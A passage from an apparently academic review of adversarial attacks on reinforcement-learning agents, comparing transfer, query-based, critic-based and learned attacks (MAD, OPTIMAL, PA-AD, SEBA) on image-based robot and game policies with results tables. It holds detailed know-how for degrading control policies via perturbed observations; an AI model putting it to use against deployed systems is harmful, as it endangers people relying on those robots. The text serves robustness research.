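This fails with FGSM because L has its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero. The attacker can instead start from a slightly randomised image, or choose a target torque a* and reduce ‖π(s′) − a*‖². The gradient of that loss at the clean image is 2Jᵀ(π(s) − a*), where J contains the derivative of each torque with respect to each pixel. In a transfer attack, both J and π(s) come from the substitute. Two policies trained on the same body may learn different gaits, so a target that disrupts the substitute's gait could be harmless to the victim's.

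Transfer attacks can still work on policies that output torques. Pan and colleagues attacked a simulated HalfCheetah trained with DDPG, an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy. At ε = 0.005, attacks using a substitute's gradients reduced its reward from 8,257 to 2,150, while attacks using the victim's own gradients reduced it to 3,448. However, the cheetah's observation was a state vector, and none of the transfer experiments above combines images with continuous actions. Huang and colleagues describe their SEBA study as the first they know of on black-box attacks in that combination, but their main comparison includes no transfer attack. These studies therefore leave open how well perturbations transfer between two image-based torque policies.

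### Estimating the victim's own gradient

An attacker who can query the agent doesn't need a substitute model. Pan and colleagues estimate the gradient by finite differences, which takes two queries per input entry, or 14,112 queries for the 7,056 entries of an 84×84 greyscale frame. Their loss is the squared distance to the torques with the lowest Q-value for continuous actions, and the cross-entropy towards the action with the lowest Q-value for discrete ones. A DQN outputs these Q-values, so one query on the clean frame is enough to find that action.

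In an appendix, Pan and colleagues give the steps of adaptive sampling, which looks for large derivatives near other large ones:

1. Pick k pixels at random and estimate the derivative at each with two queries.
2. Keep those whose derivative is at least θ in absolute value.
3. Measure the neighbours of the kept pixels, skipping any already measured.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for n iterations, and set every unmeasured derivative to zero.

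The analysis defines a pixel's neighbour as the next entry in the list, which is the pixel to its right if the image is stored row by row. It assumes that neighbouring derivatives differ by at most β in size, so a pixel with a derivative above θ + β always has a neighbour above θ. Only pixels between θ and θ + β can have a neighbour below θ, and p₁ is the probability that they do. After the first round, at least a fraction 1 − p₁ of the measured pixels is therefore above θ. If one pixel in ten is above θ and p₁ is 0.4, random sampling finds 10 useful pixels per 100 measured, while the later rounds of adaptive sampling find at least 60.

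A second result bounds the total error of the estimated gradient, provided the search has found every pixel above θ. If S of the d pixels are above θ and u is the finite-difference step, the error is at most SCu² + (d − S)θ for some constant C. The second term covers the other pixels, whose small effects the method discards. In the linear policy with 21,168 weights of 0.001, a threshold of 0.002 would discard every pixel, although the full perturbation shifts the torque by 0.66.

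Pan and colleagues tested both methods on TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with a DQN that drives from images by choosing among discrete actions. The table gives the reward over the first 500 frames. The bounds ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.10 correspond to about 13 and 26 grey levels, compared with 8 on the five-task test bed. The query counts are for ε = 0.05, and those for ε = 0.10 are almost the same.

| Attack on every frame | Queries per frame | Reward, ε = 0.05 | Reward, ε = 0.10 |
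|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 571 | 571 |
| FGSM through a substitute | 0 | 45 | 19 |
| Adaptive sampling, 10 iterations | 1,233 | 221 | 22 |
| Adaptive sampling, 20 iterations | 2,042 | 90 | 24 |
| Adaptive sampling, 40 iterations | 3,513 | 43 | 19 |
| Full finite differences | 14,112 | 12 | 15 |
| FGSM with the victim's gradients | White-box | 6 | 6 |

At the larger bound, measuring about 9 per cent of the pixels is enough to remove almost all of the reward, and more queries add little. At the smaller bound, the quality of the gradient matters much more. Going from 10 to 40 iterations nearly triples the queries and cuts the remaining reward to a fifth.

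Pan and colleagues also counted 5,926 queries for 100 iterations. Each iteration adds about 81 queries between 10 and 20 iterations, but only about 40 between 40 and 100. This drop is consistent with more and more search paths ending at a small derivative or reaching pixels the method has already measured.

Transfer attacks compare well with the query attacks here. With 40 iterations at ε = 0.05, adaptive sampling uses about 1.76 million queries over 500 frames and leaves the agent with roughly the same reward as a transfer attack from a substitute model, which needs no queries. The queries are justified if the attacker has no access to the training environment, or if the substitute transfers as badly as Yu and Sun's did on Pong. Neither query method is fast enough to use on a moving car, since 40 iterations take 3.5 seconds per frame at 1,000 queries a second.

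### One perturbation for many frames

Consecutive camera images resemble each other, so an attacker might not need a new gradient for each one. Pan and colleagues estimate the gradient on each of the first k frames and build a single perturbation from the average. They then add it to every later frame without further queries. Each frame stays in the victim's stack for several decisions, but this does not matter when the perturbation is constant, so the method also suits an attacker on the camera cable.

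On TORCS at ε = 0.05, a perturbation built from ten frames with full finite differences reduced the reward to 9, about the same as computing a new perturbation for every frame. It took 141,120 queries, compared with about 7 million for the per-frame attack. With random noise instead, the reward was 582, slightly above the clean reward. The direction of the perturbation clearly matters for this agent, unlike in the games where Zhao and colleagues found noise nearly as harmful as computed perturbations.

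Pan and colleagues then tried to save queries by choosing frames. They ranked the first k frames by how much the Q-values of the available actions varied, and used only the top fifth. They reasoned that a wrong action does more harm where the actions differ more in value. They prove a version of this, assuming also that the frame with the higher variance has the wider range of Q-values. They define the variance over a finite set of actions. With continuous torques, an attacker would have to sample torques and use a critic to estimate the value of each.

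At ε = 0.05, a perturbation computed from the 12 highest-variance frames out of 60 left a reward of 30, while one computed from the 12 lowest-variance frames left 303. Selection therefore matters when the number of frames is fixed. However, simply using the first ten frames took fewer queries and left a reward of 9. Part of this difference probably comes from the delay, because the car drives undisturbed for 60 frames with selection and for 10 without it.

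Combining selection with adaptive sampling lowers the total number of queries further. With 100 iterations on each of 12 frames, the attack uses about 71,000 queries and reduces the reward to 29. With 40 iterations, it reduces the reward only to 334, compared with 43 when it computed a new perturbation for every frame, also with 40 iterations. One plausible reason is that a poor estimate affects the whole episode if the attacker does not replace it at the next frame.

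Pan and colleagues ran the 100-iteration version on two Atari games and on two simulated control tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, which have continuous actions and vector states. Each cell below gives the reward for ε = 0.005, then for ε = 0.01.

| Environment | Clean | FGSM, victim's gradients | FGSM, substitute | Finite differences, every frame | One reused perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
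| Pong | 6 | −14 / −14 | −14 / −14 | −13 / −13 | −9 / −9 |
| Enduro | 43 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 27 / 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,257 | 3,448 / 980 | 2,150 / 1,022 | 6,174 / 1,274 | 8,264 / 1,498 |
| Hopper | 3,061 | 1,703 / 1,687 | 1,737 / 1,694 | 1,731 / 1,711 | 1,844 / 1,719 |

Reusing the perturbation does not lower the reward on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.005, where it is 8,264 with the attack and 8,257 without it. A likely explanation is that driving and running are vulnerable to different kinds of error. A constant pull to one side is harmful in nearly every frame of a drive. A running body swings its legs back and forth, so the harmful direction for a torque may reverse within one stride, and averaging the gradients would then partly cancel them. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation. Doubling ε makes the reused perturbation effective, so any cancellation is incomplete.

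Finite differences on every frame were also weak on HalfCheetah at the smaller bound, leaving a return of 6,174, compared with 2,150 for the attack using a substitute. Estimation error is very unlikely to be the cause, because a full gradient over such a short vector takes only a few dozen queries and is close to exact. The gap more likely comes from the losses the attacks used. The Hopper results are less informative because every attack at either bound leaves a return between 1,687 and 1,844.

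### Random search on the five-task test bed

Pan and colleagues' image attacks all targeted agents with discrete actions. For image-based agents with continuous actions, the main evidence is the comparison in *SEBA*, for which Huang and colleagues adapted two black-box and two white-box attacks from image classification.

SimBA, short for "simple black-box attack", changes the image in one direction at a time. A direction can be a single colour value or a smooth wave pattern across the whole frame. The attack adds a small step in a randomly chosen direction and queries the victim. It keeps the step if the loss improves. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and drops the direction if that does not help either. Each direction takes one or two queries, so 400 queries cover 200 to 400 directions.

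Square Attack usually starts from vertical stripes in which every colour value is changed by +ε or −ε. Each further query tests a square at a random position, filled with +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and the attack keeps the square only if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on. The attack works well when neighbouring pixels push the output in the same direction, since that favours changing a 12×12 block as a unit.

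Both attacks only need to know which of two images is worse for the victim. With a classifier, they compare the probability of the correct label or its lead over the next label. With torques, there are three obvious substitutes:

- The distance between the new torques and the clean ones requires only the victim's actions. Its zero gradient at the clean image is no obstacle to a method that compares values.
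- The distance to a target torque also requires only actions, but the attacker has to know which torque would be harmful.
- The value Q(s, π(s′)) ranks images by expected damage, but requires a critic.

The choice of loss affects both the strength of the attack and the access it assumes. The main text of *SEBA* does not specify which loss SimBA and Square used, so it is unclear what level of access their results assume.

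PGD and C&W use the victim's gradients and evaluate the victim 20 times per step. Both need one of the same losses, and PGD has to start away from the clean image when it uses the first loss. The returns below are again means and standard deviations over 10 seeds.

| | Clean | PGD (white-box) | C&W (white-box) | SimBA | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 ± 35 | 151 ± 50 | 183 ± 50 | 52 ± 20 | 183 ± 23 |
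| Walker Walk | 944 ± 42 | 343 ± 36 | 439 ± 29 | 69 ± 15 | 752 ± 22 |
| Walker Run | 718 ± 27 | 118 ± 16 | 134 ± 26 | 33 ± 5 | 258 ± 16 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 ± 90 | 232 ± 32 | 332 ± 41 | 2.7 ± 6.6 | 871 ± 90 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 ± 128 | 1.9 ± 5.6 | 8.2 ± 14.6 | 4.9 ± 6.7 | 652 ± 86 |
| FID | – | 109 | 111 | 78 | 118 |
| Victim queries per step | – | 20 | 20 | 400 | 202 |

SimBA removes more than 90 per cent of the return on every task and needs no training or environment steps before the attack. It also does better than PGD on four of the five tasks, even though PGD uses gradients. A cheetah with a return of 52 moves at about half a metre per second, compared with 8.6 metres per second when undisturbed.

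The result is surprising because 400 queries can explore so little of the image. If each of SimBA's directions were a single colour value, the attack would change at most 2 per cent of the frame, which would shift the torque by no more than 0.013 in the linear policy with equal weights. Either the attack used patterns that cover many pixels, or these victims are far more sensitive to some pixels than the linear policy is.

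Square gets about half as many queries and has much less effect. On Reacher Hard, the mean return is 870.7 under attack and 870.9 without it, with almost identical spreads. If each seed represents one episode, the attack removed two rewarded steps out of roughly 8,700. A small perturbation is unlikely to be the reason, since Square's FID is the highest of the four. Huang and colleagues did not include random noise in this comparison, but Square gives some idea of the effect of untargeted disturbance. On Walker Walk, the agent keeps four fifths of its return even though the perturbation is typically at the bound across almost the whole image.

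SimBA queries the policy 400 times on a single fixed image, so an attacker could run it on a private copy of the policy but not on a robot in the field. An episode of 500 decisions takes 200,000 queries. At 1,000 queries a second, the attack takes 0.4 seconds per frame.

### Damage that the current action does not show

A frame-wise attack with no critic in its loss measures how far a permitted perturbation can move the current action. It needs no rewards or resets and can run on recorded images. If the attack lowers the victim's return, as SimBA does, the victim is vulnerable at that ε. This is true even if the attack is crude, because a better one could only lower the return further.

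A high return under attack is harder to interpret. The perturbations may have failed to change the torques, or they may have changed them in ways the body and its feedback absorb. Reporting the change in action alongside the return would distinguish these cases. Zhao and colleagues measured both, so they could say that their attacks changed more actions than noise did but reduced reward only slightly more.

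Pan and colleagues add a critic, but it accounts for later rewards only partly, because its Q-values estimate the return if the attack stops after the current step. Suppose the attacker can cause one of two errors. If the attack then stops, the first reduces return by 5 units and the second by 1. But the second leaves the robot at an edge, where one more perturbation would make it fall and reduce return by 50. The critic rates the first error as worse for the victim, so the attacker chooses that one and never takes the robot to the edge.

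Frame-wise attacks can be weak for reasons other than lack of foresight. In the *SEBA* steering experiments, where later rewards play no part, Huang and colleagues found that PGD hit the target interval on 37 per cent of steps for Walker Walk and 77 per cent for Hopper Stand, with the other tasks in between. Another attack in the same study exceeded 90 per cent on all five tasks under the same perturbation bound, so most of PGD's misses came from its search or its loss rather than from the bound. For the same reason, surviving one frame-wise attack does not show that a policy is robust. The Reacher policy would have looked robust if tested only with Square, but SimBA reduced its return from 871 to 2.7.

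## Attackers built for vector states or discrete actions

SimBA starts from scratch on every frame it attacks and makes 400 queries each time. Other attackers need far fewer queries during the attack because they follow gradients, learn from experience or predict where an action will lead. Their designers tested them mostly on robots that read joint angles and on game-playing agents that choose from a small set of actions. For the SEBA study, Huang and colleagues rebuilt four of these attackers to target image-based torque policies, and two did much worse than their original results suggest.

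### Following a critic or the change in action

The critic-based attack searches for an observation that makes the victim take a low-value action. Zhang and colleagues credit it to Pattanaik and colleagues (2018) and correct an error in it. Starting from the true state s, the attack moves s′ in small steps down the gradient of

Q(s, π(s′))

and keeps s′ within the perturbation bound. The earlier version used Q(s′, π(s′)), which values the action as though the robot were really in the altered state. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful. Its gradient is the product of two slopes, the critic's with respect to the action and the policy's with respect to the observation, so the attacker needs the parameters of both networks.

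A poor critic misdirects the search, and some victims have no suitable critic. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, learns only V(s), the value of a state. An attacker can lower V(s′) instead, as Zhang and colleagues did when they trained PPO agents under this attack. But this finds observations that resemble bad situations, and the policy may respond to them with harmless actions.

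Zhang and colleagues' Robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic on recordings of the fixed policy, so it does not depend on the victim's own critic. The training loss combines the usual squared error between successive value estimates with a penalty for sharp changes in the critic's output close to a recorded action, for example within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this penalty, the critic can have steep local slopes that do not correspond to real differences in return, and the attack would follow them.

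Their maximal-action-difference (MAD) attack uses no critic and pushes the action as far as it can from the clean one. For a policy whose actions are Gaussian with mean π(s) and covariance Σ, it maximises

(π(s′) − π(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(s′) − π(s)).

This is twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean and the altered action distributions. The inverse covariance gives more weight to torques with low variance, so the same change counts 25 times as much for a torque with a standard deviation of 0.1 as for one with 0.5. For a deterministic policy, Σ is the identity matrix and the objective is the squared change in the torques, whose gradient is zero at the clean observation. Zhang and colleagues therefore use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step, to move the search away from that point.

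These attacks were tested on PPO agents with vector states. On Humanoid, the largest body, with 376 state entries, the clean return was 5,271. MAD reduced it to 1,140 and Robust Sarsa to 1,036, while the critic-based attack left it at 5,495. The ranking was different on Walker2d, where the clean return was 4,620. Robust Sarsa reduced it to 914, but MAD and the critic-based attack both left it above 4,400. The size of the change in action was evidently a poor predictor of the drop in return on Walker2d.

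### Learning an attack by trial and error

The optimal-attacker theorem implies that an attacker can use ordinary RL. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* does this with a neural network that takes in the true state and outputs a perturbation. The SEBA study calls the method OPTIMAL. Training repeats these steps:

1. Sample a perturbation Δ from the attacker's network.
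2. Clip s + Δ to the perturbation bound and give the result to the victim.
3. Let the environment execute the victim's action and return a reward r and the next state.
4. Store the state, Δ, −r and the next state.
5. After a batch of steps, update the attacker's network with PPO, so that perturbations that led to low returns become more likely.

The method does not use the victim's gradients or record its actions. It queries the victim once per environment step during training and never during the attack. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks because a neural network trained this way may fall short of the attacker in the theorem.

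The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for four PPO victims. The state vectors have 11 entries for Hopper, 17 each for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 for Ant. The perturbation bounds on the normalised states are, in the same order, 0.075, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15. The snooping attack is the eavesdropping method of Inkawhich and colleagues. The PA-AD row comes from Sun and colleagues, who used the same settings and list the same clean returns.

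| Attack | Victim's gradients | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | No | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Critic-based | Yes | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| MAD | Yes | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Snooping | No | 2,234 | 2,786 | 1,637 | 3,668 |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| OPTIMAL | No | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
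| PA-AD | Yes | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

On all four robots, OPTIMAL lowers the return more than any of the three gradient attacks above it. On HalfCheetah and Ant, Robust Sarsa makes the robot nearly stop, whereas OPTIMAL makes it move backwards and collect negative rewards. The critic-based attack lowers the return less than random noise does on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

The figures for OPTIMAL and Robust Sarsa are the lowest from several hyperparameter settings. A single training run would probably do less damage, and an attacker who tries several settings also uses samples in the runs they discard.

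The paper separates two reasons why an agent can fail under perturbed observations. Its neural network may extract the wrong features from a slightly altered input, or its policy may be fragile even when the input is interpreted perfectly. The paper isolates the second reason in a small grid world, where the agent follows a lookup table instead of a network. An attacker who shifts the agent's apparent position by one cell can still lead it into a trap repeatedly. For Atari, the paper considers the network the more likely source of weakness. An attacker who perturbs pixels then has to find patterns that mislead the network before exploiting any fragility in the policy.

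### Directing an attack in action space

PA-AD splits the attack between a director, which learns by RL what the victim should do, and an actor, which uses the victim's gradients to find an observation that makes the victim do it. In the table, PA-AD beats OPTIMAL by the most on Ant, which has the most state dimensions, and does worse than OPTIMAL only on HalfCheetah.

The difference between PA-AD and OPTIMAL is far larger on images. Sun and colleagues attacked DQN and A2C (actor-critic) agents on Atari games, training both attacks for the same number of steps and averaging scores over 1,000 episodes. In Pong, at ε = 0.0002, about a twentieth of a grey level, PA-AD lowered a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21, while OPTIMAL lowered it only to 20. In Freeway, the score fell from 34 to 9 under PA-AD and stayed at 34 under OPTIMAL. In Alien, the score was 1,623 without an attack, 256 under PA-AD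 and 1,693 under OPTIMAL.

The linear policy from the mathematical analysis suggests why OPTIMAL fails here. An RL-trained attacker starts with roughly random perturbations and strengthens those that happen to precede low returns. In the linear policy, a random pattern achieves about 24 per cent of the largest possible shift when the state has 17 entries, but only 0.7 per cent when it is a colour frame. If none of the attacker's early attempts changes the victim's behaviour, it cannot learn from the rewards. The random-noise results are consistent with this, since noise left the DQN agent's scores in Pong and Freeway unchanged but reduced Hopper's return by a third on vector states, although at a much larger bound.

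PA-AD avoids this difficulty because its actor uses gradients to turn the director's outputs into perturbations, so even the first random outputs can affect the game. Sun and colleagues suggest that transfer from a substitute model could make PA-AD black-box, but they did not test this.

### Predicting several steps ahead

An attacker can also plan with a model of the dynamics, as Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, proposed. Their algorithm has two steps and uses learned dynamics to attack agents with continuous actions. In general, an attack of this kind first fits a function f that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then links f to the victim,

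ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ + δₜ)),

and repeats the prediction for several steps to find perturbations that lead the body towards a chosen state, such as a fall. Weng and colleagues tested their attack on Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid. They found it much more effective and efficient than attacks without a model, both at lowering performance and at driving agents into unsafe states.

An attacker that compares 100 perturbation sequences over five predicted steps queries the victim 500 times without moving the robot. With the victim's gradients, it could improve a single sequence directly and would need far fewer evaluations. If the victim reads images, f has to generate a whole frame at every step instead of just the numbers in a state vector, and errors in a frame may change the victim's response.

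### The least preferred action

AdvRL-GAN, which Yu and Sun compared with transfer attacks, uses RL on images, but it searches a compressed representation of the frame instead of the pixels. A feature extractor encodes the frame, the attack adds a learned perturbation to the encoding, and a generator network decodes the result into an altered frame. The victim acts on that frame, and the attack receives the negated game reward. At the end of each episode, REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, updates the extractor and the perturbation.

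During the episode, the generator also trains against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered frames from clean ones. Three further losses pull the code towards a standard Gaussian distribution, keep the altered frame close to the original, and push the victim towards its worst action, which Yu and Sun define as the one the victim assigns the lowest probability on the clean frame.

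Unlike a list of joystick moves, a range of torques may have no single least likely value. For example, an SAC policy's probability density falls to zero at both ends of the range. The attacker also does not see this density at evaluation. An attacker could aim for the torques farthest from the current ones, but that is the MAD objective, which does not measure whether the new torques do harm. Even in Atari, the lowest probability is only a rough sign of the lowest value, because a policy may give two moves the same low probability although only one of them loses the game.

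Yu and Sun state that the worst-action loss, which is meant to be a cross-entropy, requires only the worst action and none of the victim's parameters. In their formula, however, the logarithm applies to the attack policy's own output and has no index for the action, so the loss is the same whichever action is worst. A cross-entropy on the victim's action probabilities would have the intended effect, but its gradient reaches the generator only through the victim's network. The paper does not explain how the attack could obtain this gradient without the victim's parameters.

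Yu and Sun trained the attack for 800,000 steps. Each step uses two victim queries, one on the clean frame and one on the altered frame, for a total of about 1.6 million. The table's entry for the best transfer attack is the lowest score from several attacks that use a substitute.

| Game | Clean | Best transfer attack | AdvRL-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.62 | 19.50 | −12.07 |
| Breakout | 345.83 | 44.40 | 38.23 |
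| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,890 | 1,767 |

AdvRL-GAN improves greatly on transfer from a substitute in Pong, where transfer had failed. In the other two games, a substitute does almost as well. AdvRL-GAN penalizes the average change per pixel but sets no bound on the perturbation. In Pong, the average change was about 0.04 grey levels. If the attack concentrated that change in one per cent of the pixels, each would change by about 4 levels. Yu and Sun's pictures show that the attack mainly alters the area around the paddle.

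Retraining the attack without the worst-action loss brought the victim's Pong score back to about 20.5, and removing either of the other two losses undid the attack just as completely. In Space Invaders and Chopper Command, the worst-action loss mattered less than the other two. This loss relies on a finite list of actions, so a version of the attack for torques would need a replacement for it. These results do not show how much weaker the attack would be without one.

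### Pixels, continuous actions or the rebuild

Huang and colleagues obtained the following returns on the five-task test bed at ε = 8/255.

| | Clean | Critic-based | MAD | PA-AD | OPTIMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 118 | 29 | 147 | 272 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 231 | 150 | 324 | 631 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 117 | 39 | 186 | 326 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 214 | 26 | 45 | 593 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 25 | 332 |
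| FID | – | 115 | 106 | 98 | 93 |
| Victim queries per step | – | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

MAD does the most damage on every task and OPTIMAL the least, the reverse of their order on vector states. The next table groups examples by observation and action type. The vector results come from the 2021 OPTIMAL paper and from Sun and colleagues. The pixel results come from Huang and colleagues, who attacked Rainbow agents (an extended form of DQN) on Atari games.

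| | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector state | No results for these attacks | HalfCheetah (clean 7,117): MAD 1,836, OPTIMAL −660, PA-AD −356. Ant (clean 5,687): MAD 1,759, OPTIMAL −872, PA-AD −2,580 |
| Pixels | Pong (clean 21): MAD 15, OPTIMAL 18, PA-AD −21. Alien (clean 8,858): MAD 3,364, OPTIMAL 7,400, PA-AD 443 | Cheetah Run (clean 859): MAD 29, OPTIMAL 272, PA-AD 147. Reacher Hard (clean 871): MAD 26, OPTIMAL 593, PA-AD 45 |

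Scores from different victims and perturbation bounds are not directly comparable, but MAD can serve as a baseline within each experiment. On vector states, OPTIMAL does more damage than MAD on all four bodies. On pixels, it does less than MAD in all three of Huang and colleagues' Atari games and on all five torque tasks. This suggests that pixels are the cause, since OPTIMAL loses its advantage even when actions are discrete. Sun and colleagues' independent results support this, since OPTIMAL did less damage than MAD in 12 of their 13 Atari tests.

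Continuous actions may make OPTIMAL's task easier. Agents under its attack keep 84 per cent of their score in Alien and 94 per cent in Freeway, but between 32 and 68 per cent of their return on the torque tasks. One likely reason is that a perturbation must overcome a margin to change a discrete action, but not to change a torque. OPTIMAL also had twice as many training steps on the torque tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

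PA-AD does more damage than MAD on vector states with continuous actions and on pixels with discrete actions, including all 13 of Sun and colleagues' Atari tests. The order reverses only on pixels with continuous actions, where MAD does more damage on all five tasks. Even there, PA-AD removes about 95 per cent of the return on Reacher Hard and 97 per cent on Hopper Stand, so it is weak mainly on the cheetah and the walker.

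The combination of pixel inputs and torque outputs may be hard for PA-AD, or the rebuilt version may be flawed. Huang and colleagues gave PA-AD and OPTIMAL the generator network from their own attack, and they report zero attack-time queries for both. The actor in Sun and colleagues' original PA-AD needs a gradient through the victim for every frame it alters, and the SEBA query counts for MAD and the critic-based attack include such gradient evaluations. The zero count for PA-AD therefore suggests that the generator replaced the actor. If so, the rebuilt PA-AD lacks the part that made the original effective on images.

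The count is also zero in Atari, where PA-AD still reduces the Pong score to −21, which is evidence against this explanation. It may be easier for a generator to learn one image change for each of a few moves than one for every possible torque vector. Huang and colleagues blame the number of pixels, arguing that both attackers have to explore a perturbation space with about 20,000 dimensions. That is true of OPTIMAL, but the director in the original PA-AD explores only the space of torques. Testing the original gradient-based actor against the same DrQ-SAC victims would distinguish between the two explanations.

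It is also unclear whether PA-AD has white-box access in this comparison. The SEBA study describes it as white-box in the text, but the column headings appear to group it with the black-box methods, so its scores should not count as evidence of what an attacker without gradients can do.

The pixel results with continuous actions all come from one laboratory, whose Atari baselines look weak. Under MAD at 8/255, its agents still score 15 on Pong and 21 on Freeway. Zhang and colleagues used PGD, a similar gradient attack, at 1/255 and reduced DQN agents to −21 on Pong and 0 on Freeway. Rainbow agents may be harder to attack than DQN agents, or the rebuilt MAD may be less effective than it could be. Huang and colleagues also describe the Atari victims inconsistently, as PPO agents in their overview and Rainbow agents in their results section. The conclusion about OPTIMAL still holds because Sun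 and colleagues reached it with their own victims and code, but there is no second source for the results of PA-AD on pixels with torques.

### The loss or the gradients

On Cheetah Run, the victim's return is 151 under the white-box attack PGD, 52 under the black-box attack SimBA, and 29 under the white-box attack MAD. Gradient access can't be a disadvantage, because an attacker with the victim's parameters can also run SimBA. PGD's weaker result must therefore come from how it uses the gradients, and a likely cause is the loss it optimises.

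MAD's results support this suspicion. It has the same access as PGD and evaluates the victim 11 times per step instead of 20, yet it leaves a lower return on all five tasks. But the original MAD also adds noise to its gradient steps, so its loss isn't the only difference from PGD. The main text of the SEBA study doesn't specify which loss PGD used or whether the rebuilt MAD kept the noise.

The vector experiments isolate the effect of the loss better. The critic-based attack and Robust Sarsa both follow the gradient of a value estimate through the victim, and they differ mainly in the critic. On HalfCheetah, the critic-based attack reduces the return to 5,761 and Robust Sarsa reduces it to 489. Part of the gap comes from choosing the best hyperparameters for Robust Sarsa, but this is unlikely to account for a factor of more than ten. OPTIMAL reduces the return to −660 without any gradients,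 because its objective is the return over the whole episode. On short state vectors, a better objective helps an attack more than gradient access does.

The same claim fails for OPTIMAL on images, where it has the best objective but does the least damage. An attacker needs both a good objective and an efficient way to search, and gradients matter more for the search as the number of inputs grows. In Pan and colleagues' driving experiment, where the loss was about the same, the gradient estimate that used the fewest queries left the victim with far more of its reward at ε = 0.05 than the victim's own gradients did.

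The steering experiments in the SEBA study provide another test, because the target interval specifies which outcome the loss should reward. PGD still often missed the interval, and the critic-based attack hit it on only 53 to 85 per cent of steps. PGD may therefore have had problems besides a poor choice of objective, such as an unsuitable step size, starting point or number of steps. Its perturbations were probably not too small, since its FID is higher than SimBA's.

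No single loss works best everywhere. Sun and colleagues compared three losses on DQN agents, using the victim's gradients and the same bound within each game. In RoadRunner, where the clean score was 46,278, lowering the Q-value of the chosen action reduced the score to 5,765, making the preferred action less likely reduced it to 17,012, and MAD reduced it to 36,074. In Pong, making the preferred action less likely worked best, with a score of −10 compared with 14 and 15 for the other two losses. Against an A2C agent in Seaquest, MAD reduced the score to 46, compared with 356 for making the preferred action less likely. MAD may have succeeded on the five torque tasks partly because running requires precise coordination, which almost any large change in torque disrupts.

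The available results therefore support the claim that the choice of loss can outweigh gradient access, but they do not prove that this is why SimBA beat PGD, because the two attacks also differ in their search and in their number of evaluations. A direct test would give both attacks the same loss on the same victims and plot the return against the number of evaluations. The MAD loss would suit this test because both attacks can compute it.

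## Training an attacker through a learned critic

OPTIMAL has the right goal, reducing the victim's return over a whole episode, but it struggles to find harmful image changes by trial and error. MAD finds them quickly because it follows the victim's gradients. SEBA ("sample-efficient black-box attack") targets the long-run return and searches with gradients, but without access to the victim's parameters. Huang and colleagues released it in November 2025 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026. The attacker trains its own critic to predict the victim's return under attack, then follows that critic's gradient to train a network that alters the images.

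### Two alternating stages

The generator network G takes a clean frame and outputs a perturbation, which the attack clips to ±8/255 per colour value. The shadow critic Q(s′, a) predicts the victim's discounted return after the victim sees the altered frame s′ and takes action a. A discriminator D outputs the probability that a frame is clean.

In stage 1, the attacker freezes the generator and discriminator and trains the critic. The victim acts on altered frames, and a replay buffer stores each altered frame with the action, the reward and the next altered frame. The critic minimises ½[Q(s′ₜ, aₜ) − yₜ]², where the target is

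yₜ = rₜ + γ E[Q(s′ₜ₊₁, a)], with a ~ π(· | s′ₜ₊₁).

The next frame is also altered, so the target estimates later rewards under a continuing attack. SEBA's critic, unlike Pan and colleagues', can therefore give a low value to a perturbation that only brings the robot to an edge, because the next perturbation will push the robot over.

In stage 2, the attacker freezes the critic and trains the other two networks with the losses

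L_D = −mean[log D(s) + log(1 − D(s′))]

L_G = −mean[log D(s′)] + λ mean[Q(s′, a)].

The discriminator learns to distinguish clean frames from altered ones. The generator learns to make frames that the discriminator classifies as clean and that have a low predicted return. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1, which favours lowering the return over avoiding detection. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the predicted return Q can be as high as 100, whereas reducing the discriminator's probability that a frame is clean from 0.5 to 0.1 adds only 1.6 to the loss. The generator can therefore reduce its loss by making a frame much easier to recognise as altered if this lowers the predicted return by 2.

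The attacker alternates between training the critic and training the generator. The critic first evaluates a fixed attack, and the generator then improves on it. Each stage lasts 5,000 steps, and the attacker runs the pair 20 times. According to Huang and colleagues, training the critic and generator together often makes learning unstable, because each one's target moves whenever the other changes.

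Before SEBA, Yu and Sun trained a generator against a discriminator in AdvRL-GAN, an attack that learns by RL with the negated game reward. SEBA's generator instead receives a gradient for every pixel from the critic. Huang and colleagues credit these gradients for SEBA's advantage over attackers that use RL to explore the space of perturbations.

A world model, trained before the first round, reduces the number of environment steps but has little effect on the attack's strength. It follows IRIS, an existing design that compresses each frame into a sequence of discrete tokens, predicts the next tokens and the reward with a Transformer, and decodes the tokens into a new frame. The world model generates four simulated steps from each real one, and the victim still has to supply an action for every simulated frame.

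### One frame in training and deployment

Suppose the simulator draws a running cheetah, and one colour value in the frame is 100. The generator raises it to 105 and changes each of the other 21,167 values by its own amount. The victim receives the altered frame and outputs six torques. The simulator applies them and returns the next frame and a reward of 0.6, because the cheetah is moving at 6 m/s.

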